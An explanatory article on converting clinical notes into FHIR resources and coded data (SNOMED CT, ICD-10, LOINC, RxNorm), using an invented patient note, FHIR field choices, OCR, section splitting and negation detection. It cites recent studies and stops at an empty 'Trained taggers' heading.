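# Converting clinical notes into FHIR and coded data with language models

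## Clinical notes, FHIR and medical code systems

A clinical note is free text in which a doctor, nurse or other clinician records what happened to a patient, such as an admission note, a daily progress note or a discharge letter. Hospitals keep notes in the electronic health record alongside structured data, such as laboratory results and prescriptions, which is stored in named fields that software can search or send elsewhere. Converting a note means finding the clinical facts in the text and rewriting them as structured data. The usual target is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard published by the organisation Health Level Seven (HL7) for representing and exchanging health data. In a FHIR record, codes from published lists of medical concepts identify the diseases, drugs and tests. Human coders and specialised software have done this work for years, and large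 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of it too.

Most of the clinical record is text. In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier literature that puts the unstructured share at about 80%. Their own hospital, University Hospital Essen in Germany, produces about 140,000 discharge letters and 2.9 million progress notes a year, or roughly 8,000 progress notes a day.

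### Why notes resist computation

Take an invented note:

> 72F, T2DM. Denies chest pain. ?PE, CTPA neg. Mother breast ca. Metformin 500 mg bd, stopped 3/5 (AKI). Penicillin: rash. Hb 9.8.

A clinician understands this in a few seconds. Software has to get past a trap in nearly every phrase.

| Text | Meaning | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| 72F | A 72-year-old woman | The age holds only for the day of writing |
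| T2DM | Type 2 diabetes mellitus | No date of onset |
| Denies chest pain | She reports no chest pain | A negated symptom |
| ?PE, CTPA neg | The doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung); a CT pulmonary angiogram, a scan of those arteries, was negative | An excluded diagnosis |
| Mother breast ca | Her mother has or had breast cancer ("ca" for carcinoma) | A relative's disease |
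| Metformin 500 mg bd | A diabetes drug, 500 milligrams twice a day (Latin *bis die*) | Looks like a current prescription |
| stopped 3/5 (AKI) | She stopped taking it on 3 May or 5 March because of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function | A stopped drug and an ambiguous date with no year |
| Penicillin: rash | Penicillin gave her a rash | A reaction, not a prescription |
| Hb 9.8 | Haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, at 9.8 | A missing unit |

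A keyword search for chest pain, pulmonary embolism and breast cancer, including their abbreviations, would wrongly return this woman for all three. The abbreviations are also ambiguous, since "PE" can also mean physical examination or pleural effusion, and "ca" can mean calcium. A reader can tell which meaning the writer intended only from the surrounding words.

Whether the patient is anaemic depends on the missing unit. She is anaemic at 9.8 grams per decilitre, but some European laboratories report haemoglobin in millimoles per litre, and 9.8 millimoles per litre is about 15.8 grams per decilitre, which is normal for a woman. A person would guess the unit from the country and the hospital, but a converter given only the note has no safe way to guess it.

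Copied text adds a difficulty that can't be seen in any single note. Clinicians often paste yesterday's note into today's and edit it. If someone pastes in a metformin line from before the kidney injury, the record lists the drug as both current and stopped, and the outdated entry is in the newer note. *Infherno* (Frei, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in tests of a system that turns notes into FHIR. The language models often skipped drugs that appeared before or outside a letter's discharge medication list, because it was unclear whether the list replaced those mentions. The human annotation also needed judgement, as the team had to remove drug allergies from its list of medications by hand.

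### What structured data is for

Software can act on structured data without anyone rereading the chart. SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?* lists the main uses of its large clinical terminology: real-time advice to clinicians, finding patients who need follow-up or a change of treatment, audit, research, and monitoring population health. The organisation is promoting its own product, but it concedes that a terminology achieves nothing until somebody builds it into an application. For example, a prescribing system can warn a doctor who is about to order a penicillin if the record holds the patient's earlier rash as coded data, but the words "Penicillin: rash" in free text will not normally set off an alert.

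A language model can answer questions directly from clinical notes, but Frei and colleagues argue that converting the notes first saves time and money. A hospital can then extract the facts once and query them many times, whereas the model would have to process the same documents again for every question. They add that the extracted structure must preserve the relevant information. Later queries cannot find a fact that the converter left out. The cost argument weakens as models get cheaper, but alerts, registries and other hospitals' systems still need data in a fixed form.

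### A FHIR resource

FHIR divides a record into resources, which are small documents of defined types. A Condition holds a diagnosis or problem, an Observation a measurement or finding, and a MedicationStatement a medicine that the patient takes or took. Systems commonly exchange resources as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. Here is a shortened version of HL7's *Condition-example.json*, with a placeholder for the formal identifier of the code system:

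```json
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "clinicalStatus": { "coding": [{ "code": "active" }] },
  "verificationStatus": { "coding": [{ "code": "confirmed" }] },
  "code": {
    "coding": [{
      "system": "(identifier of SNOMED CT)",
      "code": "39065001",
      "display": "Burn of ear"
    }],
    "text": "Burnt Ear"
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
  "onsetDateTime": "2012-05-24"
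}
```

The `code` field identifies the problem with a number for software and words for people. The `subject` field points to a separate Patient resource. The two status fields hold much of the clinical meaning. According to HL7's *Resource Condition*, `verificationStatus` can be unconfirmed, provisional, differential, confirmed, refuted or entered-in-error. Changing only this value from confirmed to refuted turns a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism into a record that it was ruled out.

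HL7 also gives guidance on which resource type to use, though it leaves some room for judgment. A headache that helps to establish a diagnosis of meningitis belongs in an Observation, while a headache that needs long-term management can be a Condition. An allergy can appear as a Condition, but decision-support software needs it recorded as an AllergyIntolerance. A family history of heart disease can go in a FamilyMemberHistory resource or, if it is enough of a concern, on the patient's own problem list. Each Condition describes one instance of a problem, so refuting one record of a wound does not mean that the patient has no wounds.

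Even within one resource type, there can be more than one right answer. Frei and colleagues give the example of a broken bone in the left hand. FHIR accepts either the general code for a fracture, with the left hand named in the separate body-site field, or a single code that already includes the left hand. This makes it harder to score a converter by comparing its output with a reference answer, because a mismatch is not necessarily an error.

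Release 5 (R5) is the current published version of FHIR, and HL7 has put a second full draft of R6 to a vote in its *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*. Many systems still run R4. In Ward Weistra's report on the 2025 State of FHIR survey, 31 of 78 respondents named R4 as their country's main version, though Weistra advises treating the results as qualitative. The Essen hospital's server, which holds over two billion resources, uses R4, and so does *Infherno*. The difference between releases can break a conversion, because a Condition without `clinicalStatus` can be valid in R4 but invalid in R5, which made the field compulsory and added "unknown" to its permitted values.

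### Bundles, profiles, value sets and terminology servers

The invented note contains at least eight separate facts, so representing it in FHIR takes several resources. FHIR groups these in a container called a Bundle. *Infherno*, for instance, returns everything it extracts from a document as one Bundle.

For a Condition, the base FHIR standard prescribes the status codes but gives only examples of diagnosis codes, so two hospitals can both follow FHIR and still use different code systems. A profile is a set of extra rules that narrows a resource for a country, programme or use. For example, an example guide from HL7 PT, the Portuguese branch of HL7, fixes ICD-10-CM as the system for a Condition's diagnosis code and SNOMED CT as the system for its body site. Software called a validator then checks each resource against the standard and the profile.

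A value set lists the codes that a field may contain, either one by one or by a rule. The body-site field, for example, might accept only those SNOMED CT concepts that refer to parts of the body. Since value sets can run to many thousands of codes and the underlying systems keep changing, applications usually put their questions to a terminology server. HL7's *Terminology Service* describes the operations that matter most for conversion:

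- Lookup takes a code and returns its meaning. For LOINC code 1963-8 the server returns "Bicarbonate [Moles/volume] in Serum".
- Expand returns the codes in a value set, if need be only those that match some typed text such as "abdo".
- Validate-code checks whether a code exists and whether the value set allows it.

HL7's sample replies show three ways a code can fail a check. The server rejects 2324-4 because LOINC has no such code. It rejects 22298006, the SNOMED CT code for myocardial infarction (a heart attack), because the field accepts only organisms. It also flags a real code with the wrong label and returns the correct label. The server never receives the note, so it will accept a valid code for breast cancer in this woman's record although the cancer was her mother's.

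### What each code system covers

SNOMED CT is the broadest of the code systems in common use. Its international edition, released monthly, contains more than 360,000 concepts covering diagnoses, findings, procedures, body structures, organisms and drug products. Each concept has a numeric code that doesn't describe it, plus one or more human-readable terms, so synonyms share a code. Concepts also link to one another. In SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, viral pneumonia "is a" pneumonia, which "is a" infectious disease of the lung. A search for pneumonia can therefore find patients whose doctors recorded viral pneumonia.

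ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, sorts illnesses into categories for counting. Countries publish their own versions, such as ICD-10-CM in the United States. SNOMED International calls ICD-10 a statistical classification and maintains maps from SNOMED CT to such classifications so that hospitals can reuse clinical data for reimbursement and statistics. The two systems divide up medicine differently. For example, HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* pairs a SNOMED CT code meaning "Burn of ear" with the ICD-10-CM code T20.21, which means a second-degree burn of any part of the ear except the eardrum. A coder who had only the words "burnt ear" could assign the SNOMED CT code but would have to find the degree of the burn elsewhere to assign T20.21.

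LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) identifies measurements, observations and documents. The Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026) reports more than 112,000 concepts, with new releases every February and August. LOINC codes for laboratory tests are detailed. The bicarbonate code above is specifically for an amount of substance per volume of serum, and haemoglobin has different codes for measurement by mass and by moles. Because "Hb 9.8" has no unit, both its value and its LOINC code are uncertain.

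RxNorm supplies standard names and identifiers for medicines sold in the United States. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* shows five names that different databases use for the same naproxen tablet, such as "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD". RxNorm groups them under one name, "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", and one identifier, 198013. The full name consists of ingredient, strength and dose form, but RxNorm also has entries for the ingredient alone or with its strength, which helps when the writer leaves out the dose form, as in "Metformin 500 mg". Other countries need other lists. The Essen team codes drugs with the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification and procedures with the German OPS catalogue.

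The Human Phenotype Ontology is narrower but more detailed. It describes the observable features of disease, especially genetic disease, precisely enough for software to compare a patient's features with those of known disorders. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* reports annotations for over 8,100 rare diseases, and nearly all diagnostic tools in clinical genetics use it. It may be the most useful system for a child with an undiagnosed syndrome, but it adds little for the 72-year-old with diabetes.

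The OMOP Common Data Model is a way of organising a research database, not a code system, though it is often listed with them. Named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, it is used by a research community called OHDSI to bring records from many sources into one structure, as HL7's *OMOP CDM* explains. According to the project's own description, in a copy hosted by Vanderbilt HIPLab, standardised vocabularies are central to the model, so that the same analysis can run on every participating database. Roughly speaking, OMOP is useful for studying large numbers of patients at once, and FHIR for exchanging one patient's data between systems.

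### From note to record

The conversion has six steps: prepare, extract, map, assemble, validate and review. The diabetes in the example note is the easiest fact to follow through them.

Preparation makes the text usable, for instance by splitting a long letter into sections or removing names. Extraction finds "T2DM" and determines its context attributes: whether the fact is negated or uncertain, past or current, and about the patient or someone else. Mapping assigns a code for type 2 diabetes. Assembly puts the code into a Condition, links the Condition to the right Patient and adds it to a Bundle. Validation checks the Bundle with a validator and a terminology server. In review, a person compares the result with the note.

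The process includes review because later steps can miss an early mistake. If extraction attributes the mother's cancer to the patient, mapping will still produce the correct code for that cancer, assembly will build a well-formed Condition, and the validator will pass it.

Manual coding is the oldest way to convert clinical notes. In many hospitals, human coders read the record after discharge and assign codes, mainly for payment and statistics. They can use the whole chart and ask the doctor what an entry like "3/5" meant, but they are slow. Even checking converted notes takes a long time. Eryılmaz and colleagues had clinicians review the output for only 30 real letters, and cite the workload as the reason for the small sample.

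Rule-based software works from dictionaries and patterns. For example, it might mark any symptom that closely follows "denies" as negated, and anything after "mother" as family history. Trained language-processing software learns to label such phrases from notes that people have annotated. A typical system chains several components, one to find the names of diseases and drugs, another to connect each drug with its dose, and another to link each name to a code. Frei and colleagues object that these tools are built for narrow tasks and fixed output formats, so they adapt poorly to complicated clinical text and often produce incomplete records. That criticism is fair, but a narrow tool can be enough for a hospital that only wants haemoglobin values.

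A large language model can do several of the steps at once, either by following written instructions or after further training on examples. An early system, FHIR-GPT, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, produced only MedicationStatements, and some of its output was not readable JSON. The two more recent systems produce more types of resource. The Essen team trained an open model, MedGemma 27B, on synthetic discharge letters that another model had written from structured patient data, so the team did not have to annotate thousands of real ones. Their model writes an intermediate JSON file that includes codes, which a separate search module then corrects. *Infherno* uses a general-purpose model that searches a terminology server as it works and builds each resource with a programming library. The library reports formatting errors so that the model can try again.

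## Deciding what to convert and into what

A hospital can use its notes without converting them by having a language model read the text whenever a question comes up. Whether this is better than converting them depends mostly on how often the hospital will ask questions and how much harm a wrong answer can do.

### Converting in advance or querying the text

*LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes a prototype that does not convert the notes. It extends Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which clinicians and researchers use to write rules for quality measures and decision support, such as finding patients who have a diabetes code and take insulin. Ordinary CQL works only on structured data. The prototype handles structured data as usual and calls a language model only when a rule refers to a DocumentReference, the FHIR resource that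 points to a document such as a clinical note.

The model first rewrites that part of the rule as a query in plain English. The software splits a long note into pieces that the model can process, and the model picks out the facts relevant to the query from each piece. The software collects these facts into one document, and the model uses it to answer the query true or false. The CQL engine uses that answer to evaluate the rest of the rule.

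To test this, the team wrote 100 queries, half true and half false, about notes from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records. Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct answered 72% correctly, with 17 false positives and 11 misses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 93% correctly, with 3 false positives and 4 misses. Both are small models from 2024 that a hospital can run on its own machines, so current models would probably do better. But the queries may have been fairly easy. The paper's example of a false query is about a heart attack that isn't mentioned in the note, which is a simpler case than "?PE, CTPA neg". Eapen and colleagues don't report how many of the false queries involved negated or excluded diagnoses.

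They point out that decision support needs stricter error handling than quality measurement, and their counts show why. Llama answered "true" 49 times when the right number was 50, because its misses and false positives almost cancelled out. That is good enough for estimating a percentage, but seven individual answers were wrong, and a decision-support tool would have acted on each of them.

False positives and false negatives also stop cancelling out when a condition is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease and that Llama's error rates stay the same. It would find 92 of them and wrongly flag 594 others, so only about 13% of the flagged patients would have the disease. This figure is rough because the false positive rate is based on just three errors, but a score from a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives can clearly overstate how well a system will work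 when most cases are negative.

Querying text also means paying for the model to reread the notes for every question, which Frei and colleagues object to. At the Essen hospital, ten questions about one year's progress notes would take 29 million readings, while extraction would take 2.9 million longer ones. If a full extraction cost as much as five questions, it would be cheaper from the sixth question on. A hospital can reduce the cost of querying by first using coded data to select patients. That helps less with speed, which matters for drug alerts because they have to appear while the doctor is still writing the order.

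Converting notes in advance requires someone to decide which facts matter before knowing what people will ask. If a hospital extracts only diagnoses and drugs, a researcher who later wants to know which patients live alone must go back to the notes. Mistakes also last longer, because other systems can copy a misread diagnosis from the structured record, and their users may never see the original sentence. Querying the notes directly uses the original text every time and benefits from better models, although a new model may answer the same question differently.

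It therefore seems best for most hospitals to convert the facts needed for alerts, data exchange and frequent reports, keep every original note, and query the notes to answer unusual questions.

### Choosing a target for each use

The hospital has to choose resource types, a profile, code systems and a level of detail for the facts worth converting. The intended use determines most of these choices.

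For billing, the hospital needs the diagnoses it dealt with during one visit or stay, coded in the version of ICD-10 that the payer accepts. In FHIR these are Conditions with the category `encounter-diagnosis`, and the Encounter resource records their rank as primary, secondary and so on. Whether a disease is still active matters less for billing. In its draft of the next FHIR release, HL7 accepts an unknown clinical status for conditions taken from an insurance claim, because a claim describes one point in time. It advises against an unknown status for conditions on a problem list.

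A doctor who admits the woman in the example note next month needs to know that she has diabetes, no longer takes metformin, and once got a rash from penicillin. For direct care, the status fields therefore matter at least as much as the precision of the codes. A fact without a suitable code is still worth sending as text.

Researchers need the same facts in the same form for every patient. To study kidney injury in people taking metformin, they would need to know when and why any patient stopped the drug, details that billing is unlikely to require. They might also have to separate patients who denied chest pain from those who were never asked, but problem lists usually record neither fact.

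Using the most detailed target for everything has drawbacks, because each extra field adds a chance of error and more work for a reviewer. Frei and colleagues also expect that covering more resource types would require longer instructions to the model, which would increase cost and slow its output. A target that is too narrow causes problems as well. Their converter could produce only Patients, Conditions and MedicationStatements, so it could not record a minor complaint as an Observation.

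The profile can rule out output that base FHIR allows. For the International Patient Summary, a standard extract for sharing a patient's essential data, HL7 requires units of measurement to come from the UCUM code system. The bare "Hb 9.8" is acceptable in base R4 but would need more information to meet such a profile.

### Equivalent encodings

Even after these choices, FHIR often allows several correct versions of the same fact, such as the one-code and two-code records of a broken left hand. HL7's rule for Conditions is to leave a property's separate field empty when the code already includes that property. A search of `bodySite` for the left hand will therefore miss every fracture recorded with a single code, unless the search software uses SNOMED CT's links between injuries and parts of the body.

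Dosage has the same problem. Frei and colleagues note that FHIR accepts dosage either as free text or in structured fields. "500 mg bd" is enough for a pharmacist, but software that checks the total daily dose needs the amount and frequency as separate values to calculate 1,000 mg. A converter can fill in both forms, as long as they agree.

Examination findings vary even more. HL7's *Resource Observation* gives four ways to record that a patient's abdomen is tender:

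| `code` | `value` |
|---|---|
| Examination | Abdomen tender |
| Abdominal examination | Tenderness |
| Abdominal tenderness | Found, or true |
| Abdominal tenderness | (no value) |

If the value in the third row were false, the record would mean that the abdomen was not tender, but software that read only the code would conclude that it was. HL7 warns that unrestricted use of all four patterns makes it hard for software to recognise equivalent findings and interpret them safely. It expects countries and organisations to choose a pattern in their profiles. A hospital should make that choice before it converts anything, partly because scoring against a reference standard will otherwise count differences in pattern as mistakes.

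### The expected output for the example note

Suppose the target is a record for direct care in base R4, the doctor wrote the example note on 10 June 2026, and the hospital already has a Patient resource for the woman. A reasonable output would be as follows, with names in place of the codes that the mapping step would add.

| Text | Resource | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 72F | Patient (existing) | `gender`: female |
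| T2DM | Condition | Type 2 diabetes; `clinicalStatus`: active; `verificationStatus`: confirmed |
| Denies chest pain | None | Stays as text |
| ?PE, CTPA neg | Condition | Pulmonary embolism; `verificationStatus`: refuted |
| Mother breast ca | FamilyMemberHistory | `status`: partial; `relationship`: mother; `condition.code`: breast cancer |
| Metformin 500 mg bd, stopped 3/5 | MedicationStatement | `status`: stopped; `statusReason`: acute kidney injury |
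| AKI | Condition | Acute kidney injury; `verificationStatus`: confirmed |
| Penicillin: rash | AllergyIntolerance | `code`: penicillin; `clinicalStatus`: active; `verificationStatus`: unconfirmed; `reaction.manifestation`: rash |
| Hb 9.8 | Observation | `status`: unknown; `valueQuantity.value`: 9.8; no unit |

The converter should link to the existing Patient resource and leave its date of birth unchanged. A woman who was 72 on a given day in 2026 could have been born in 1953 or 1954, so her age isn't enough to determine even her birth year.

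**Conditions.** The diabetes is straightforward to convert, apart from the missing date of onset. Whether to record the embolism is more debatable. HL7 says that records generally don't list conditions a patient doesn't have, except when someone had reason to believe the patient had the condition and later evidence showed otherwise. A suspicion strong enough to justify a scan arguably qualifies, and the next doctor will want to know that a colleague has already checked for a clot. If the embolism is recorded as refuted, searches for patients with pulmonary embolism must exclude refuted records to avoid including her.

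The embolism has no `clinicalStatus`, since calling it active would contradict the refutation. The kidney injury also has none, because the note doesn't record whether her kidneys recovered. R4 allows both omissions, but HL7's best-practice guideline is to include the field on problem-list items. Someone would therefore have to find out whether her kidneys recovered before adding the injury to that list. R5 would require a value in both cases, but the current draft of R6 makes the field optional again, according to HL7's list of changes.

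**FamilyMemberHistory.** HL7's *Resource FamilyMemberHistory* requires the fields `status`, `patient` and `relationship`. `patient` refers to the woman, and `relationship` identifies her mother as the person who had the disease. The status is partial because the note gives only one fact about the mother and omits details such as her age at diagnosis, which matters when doctors assess inherited risk. The resource can hold information as vague as "some sort of cancer", so the converter doesn't need to guess a type of breast cancer.

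**MedicationStatement.** This is the right resource because the note reports what the patient took. As HL7's *Resource MedicationStatement* explains, an order for a drug belongs in a MedicationRequest. Here is the full resource, without codes:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationStatement",
  "status": "stopped",
  "statusReason": [{ "text": "Acute kidney injury" }],
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Metformin" },
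  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
  "dateAsserted": "2026-06-10",
  "dosage": [{
    "text": "500 mg bd",
    "timing": {
      "repeat": { "frequency": 2, "period": 1, "periodUnit": "d" }
    },
    "doseAndRate": [{
      "doseQuantity": { "value": 500, "unit": "mg" }
    }]
  }],
  "note": [{ "text": "stopped 3/5 (AKI)" }]
}
```

The kidney injury goes in `statusReason`, the field for why the drug has its current status. A converter could easily put it in the similarly named `reasonCode`, but that field is for why a patient takes a drug, so the record would mean that she took metformin to treat kidney injury. Diabetes would be the obvious entry for `reasonCode`, but the doctor didn't write that down, so the output leaves it empty.

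The stop date would normally go in `effectivePeriod`. FHIR accepts a year alone, or a year and month, but not a day and month without a year. Someone who knows how the hospital writes dates could determine what "3/5" means. Until then, it is safer to keep the original wording in `note`. `dateAsserted` also matters because, as HL7 points out, the status applies only to the moment someone reported it. Doctors sometimes restart metformin once the kidneys recover, so a later note may correctly list it as active.

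**AllergyIntolerance.** The note doesn't establish whether the rash was a true allergy or an intolerance (a reaction that does not appear to be allergic), so the converter should omit the `type` field, according to HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*. The `code` field can hold either a substance or a condition, and "penicillin" fits better here than "penicillin allergy". The entry is based on two words, so "unconfirmed" is a cautious status, and prescribing software can still check new orders against an unconfirmed entry.

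The `criticality` field, an estimate of how dangerous another exposure could be, is harder to fill in. HL7 recommends "low" by default when there is no sign of a greater risk, but that advice assumes a clinician has assessed the patient, and a converter has not. Leaving this optional field empty seems better than entering "low" just because information is missing.

HL7's *Quantity.profile.xml*, the formal definition of a measured amount, makes the number, the unit and the unit's code all optional, so a FHIR Observation with a haemoglobin of 9.8 and no unit is valid R4. The converter can't flag the missing unit in `dataAbsentReason`, the field for missing results, because R4 forbids that field when a value is present. The warning has to go in `note` instead. The converter should keep the test name as the text "Hb", because the LOINC code also depends on the unit, and it should not mark the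 result as low.

Finding the original result would be better still. The hospital's laboratory system probably has the same measurement with its unit, date and code, and linking to that record would also avoid a duplicate.

**What stays as text.** "Denies chest pain" does not need its own resource in a record for direct care. HL7 suggests putting a patient's denial in the `note` field of a Condition. The Condition for the refuted embolism is a sensible place for this one, since chest pain is a common symptom of a clot in the lung. A research project that needs to search for the denial could use an Observation with the code for chest pain and the value "no". HL7 prefers a coded answer there to true or false, because the answer may be "unknown".

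The converter should also keep the doctor's own words beside each code, such as "T2DM" in the text part of the diabetes code. The full note stays in the record as a DocumentReference, and the Observation and the MedicationStatement can both link to it through their `derivedFrom` fields.

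## Preparing the text and extracting the facts

A converter needs the doctor's exact words to produce the expected output for the example note. In practice, it may receive a scanned letter, a long text without clear sections, or a German note that has to be matched to English terms. Preparing such notes makes them easier to process but can also change their meaning before extraction begins.

### Scanned pages

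Letters from other hospitals often arrive as scans. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into text, and every later step works from that text. Wiest, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to extract tumour stages and related findings from 100 pathology reports on bowel cancer. The model got 87% of the values right. In four cases, the OCR software caused the error by misreading poor scans or handwriting. For example, it read "N1" as "N:" and "MA" as "M1", the code for cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body. The model then copied the wrong characters. Switching to another OCR program raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

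If OCR misreads a scan as "M1", a reviewer can't catch the mistake by comparing the record with the OCR text, because both contain it. The reviewer needs the scanned image as well.

Newer vision-language models read the image directly and use the surrounding words to work out unclear ones. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that on badly damaged pages this ability can lead a model to supply plausible text that isn't there. On a prescription, a model could misread a smudged drug name as a more common drug. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, tested such models on handwritten Indian prescriptions and scored invented drugs separately from misread doses. No model was best on all four of their measures.

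One safeguard is to accept a drug name only if it also appears in separate OCR text. The first version of this check in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) required an exact match, so it rejected correct names that the OCR software had misspelt. Allowing near matches avoids that problem. But the check has no list of real drugs, so if the OCR software misreads a drug as another plausible word, the wrong name can still pass.

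### Sections, translation and abbreviations

Headings give context that the sentences below them leave out. "Breast cancer" refers to a relative's disease under Family history and to the patient's under Diagnoses. If software doesn't detect where the family history ends, it may assign the patient's own diseases to the mother.

*CNSight* (Surana, Law and colleagues, 2025) compared tools for splitting notes into sections, using 1,000 notes from MIMIC-IV. Like most work on extraction, it reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the system finds). F1 reaches 1, or 100 on a percentage scale, only when both are perfect. On continuous text, the rule-based toolkit medspaCy scored 88.3 and GPT-5-mini scored 63.9. GPT-5-mini was usually right when it marked a boundary, but it found only half of the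 boundaries. On the task of assigning single sentences to sections, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 80.8 to 78.0.

MIMIC-IV notes suit a rule-based tool because they come from one hospital and have fairly regular headings, and stronger models than GPT-5-mini are now available. Still, there is little reason to pay for a language model to find headings that a simple pattern can match.

Translation is sometimes necessary because a code system has no complete edition in the language of the notes. In *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026) translated German notes into English for this reason. They relied on the published accuracy of their translation model and did not test it on their own notes, so it is unclear how many facts the translation changed. The Essen team avoided translation by training its model on German letters.

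Even doctors misread abbreviations. In a 2015 Sydney study cited in *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, up to 47% of general practitioners misinterpreted common abbreviations from a local hospital's discharge letters.

Tang and colleagues built software that stores sample sentences for each possible meaning of an abbreviation and picks the meaning whose samples are most like the surrounding text. Its accuracy was 96.1% on one English test set but 64.5% on another with more than 380 abbreviations, many of them rare. Expanding abbreviations before linking terms to codes raised the F1 score for linking by 2.2 points on one dataset and lowered it by 0.2 points on another.

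Knowing which department a note comes from helps a system expand abbreviations correctly. The system in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* expands "PCI" in cardiology text to "percutaneous coronary intervention", a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries, but may choose another meaning in text from other departments. It keeps the abbreviation in brackets after the expansion so a reader can spot a wrong guess.

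### Rewriting the whole note

A language model can do most of this preparation in one step. Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to standardise 1,618 notes from an American neurology clinic. They prompted it to expand abbreviations, correct spelling and grammar, replace informal terms with standard ones, and sort everything under seven headings without losing any data. On average, it expanded 15.8 abbreviations per note, corrected 4.9 grammatical and 3.3 spelling errors, and replaced 3.1 non-standard terms. The team estimated that each note took about 20 seconds and cost between 1 and 10 US cents.

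The evidence that no content was lost is weaker. A detailed comparison of 20 notes with their originals found nothing missing, but 20 notes are too few to rule out occasional losses. Completeness also scored 4.04 out of 5, the lowest of five quality ratings, while the others were all above 4.7. GPT-4 helped produce these ratings, so it was partly evaluating its own output.

The prompt would also be risky elsewhere. It used "MS" as its example of an abbreviation that depends on context, and expanded it to "multiple sclerosis". This was usually a safe guess, because the team had selected notes with diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis. But Hier and colleagues point out that "MS" can also mean mental status or morphine sulfate, so in another department the same prompt could cause morphine sulfate to be recorded as multiple sclerosis. The prompt also had no separate heading for allergies or family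 history, so "Mother breast ca" would probably end up under HISTORY with the patient's own diseases.

Errors in a rewritten note are hard to catch because every later step uses the new text. Suppose a model changes "stopped 3/5" to "stopped on 3 May 2026". Extraction copies the date, assembly puts it in `effectivePeriod`, and the validator accepts it because it is a complete date. A reviewer who compares the record with the rewritten note finds that they agree. Only the original note shows that the doctor gave no year and that the month is ambiguous.

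Models add details when they rewrite text, even when told not to. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, asked small open models to turn patients' own accounts into clinical summaries without adding anything. The summaries kept more facts than extraction into a fixed form, which had no field for exposures or home remedies, but they also included plausible details the models had invented. This may be an acceptable trade-off when the aim is to answer an exam question, as it was in their tests, but a medical record shouldn't contain invented details.

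The safest approach is to run extraction on the original text and store any expansions beside it. If a model has to return edited text, software can align the result with the original. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, had models delete negated passages from radiology reports. Their software then found the smallest set of edits that would turn the original into the model's version and discarded anything the model had added, so the filtered report contained only words from the original. This works well for deletions, but a freely reworded note shares too few words with the original to align reliably.

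### Mentions, context and links

Extraction means finding mentions, setting their context attributes and linking related items. In "Metformin 500 mg bd, stopped 3/5 (AKI)", the mentions are the drug, its strength, the frequency, the date and the kidney injury. The context attributes record that the patient herself took the drug and no longer takes it. The links connect "500 mg" and "bd" to metformin, and the date and the kidney injury to the decision to stop it.

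Each task can fail even if the others succeed. In a list of six drugs, a system could find every name and dose but attach one dose to the wrong drug. A high score for finding mentions therefore doesn't mean the resulting record is safe to use.

### Rules

NegEx, a method from 2001, is still a common starting point for detecting negation. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* explains that NegEx uses text patterns and three lists of phrases. One list contains phrases that negate what follows them, such as "no signs of", and another contains phrases that negate what comes before them, such as "unlikely". The third contains phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacteria.

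In the phrase "Denies chest pain", a dictionary lookup first finds the symptom "chest pain". NegEx then finds "denies" just before it and marks the symptom as negated. A related method, ConText, applies the same idea to other attributes, such as family history. These rules need very little computation, and a reviewer can see which phrase led to a decision.

Small changes in wording can make negation rules fail. In "Denies chest pain, reports breathlessness", a rule that applies up to the full stop also negates the breathlessness. "?PE, CTPA neg" is harder because "neg" refers to the scan, and interpreting it requires the knowledge that this scan looks for pulmonary embolism. A rule could cover this pair, but every other combination of test and disease would need one too. Weng and colleagues cite a report in which an infarct (tissue death from a blocked blood supply) "cannot be excluded".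 The phrase contains two negative words, but the radiologist still suspects an infarct.

*Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* gives a breakdown of 87 errors that NegEx made on radiology reports, even after experts had adjusted its rules:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Treated a speculative statement as a negation | 37 |
| Did not recognise the negating phrase | 21 |
| Applied the negation to the wrong words | 16 |
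| Misread a symbol | 6 |
| Other | 7 |

A trained model called ALBERT made only nine errors in the same comparison.

*ClinicalBench* (2026) reports that NegEx had a recall of 77.8% in its original evaluation, so it missed more than a fifth of negations. Each missed negation can result in a record of a disease the patient doesn't have. *ClinicalBench* extends the method to 122 phrases and seven kinds of context. On 189 physician-labelled mentions, the extended rules reached an F1 score of 0.970 for negation. More than half of the remaining errors came from marking a fact as possible because a word like "likely" was nearby.

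These good results may not carry over to another hospital. *Negation's Not Solved* argued in 2014 that negation methods are easy to tune to one set of notes but don't necessarily work on others. A hospital should therefore test its rules on its own notes.

### Trained taggers

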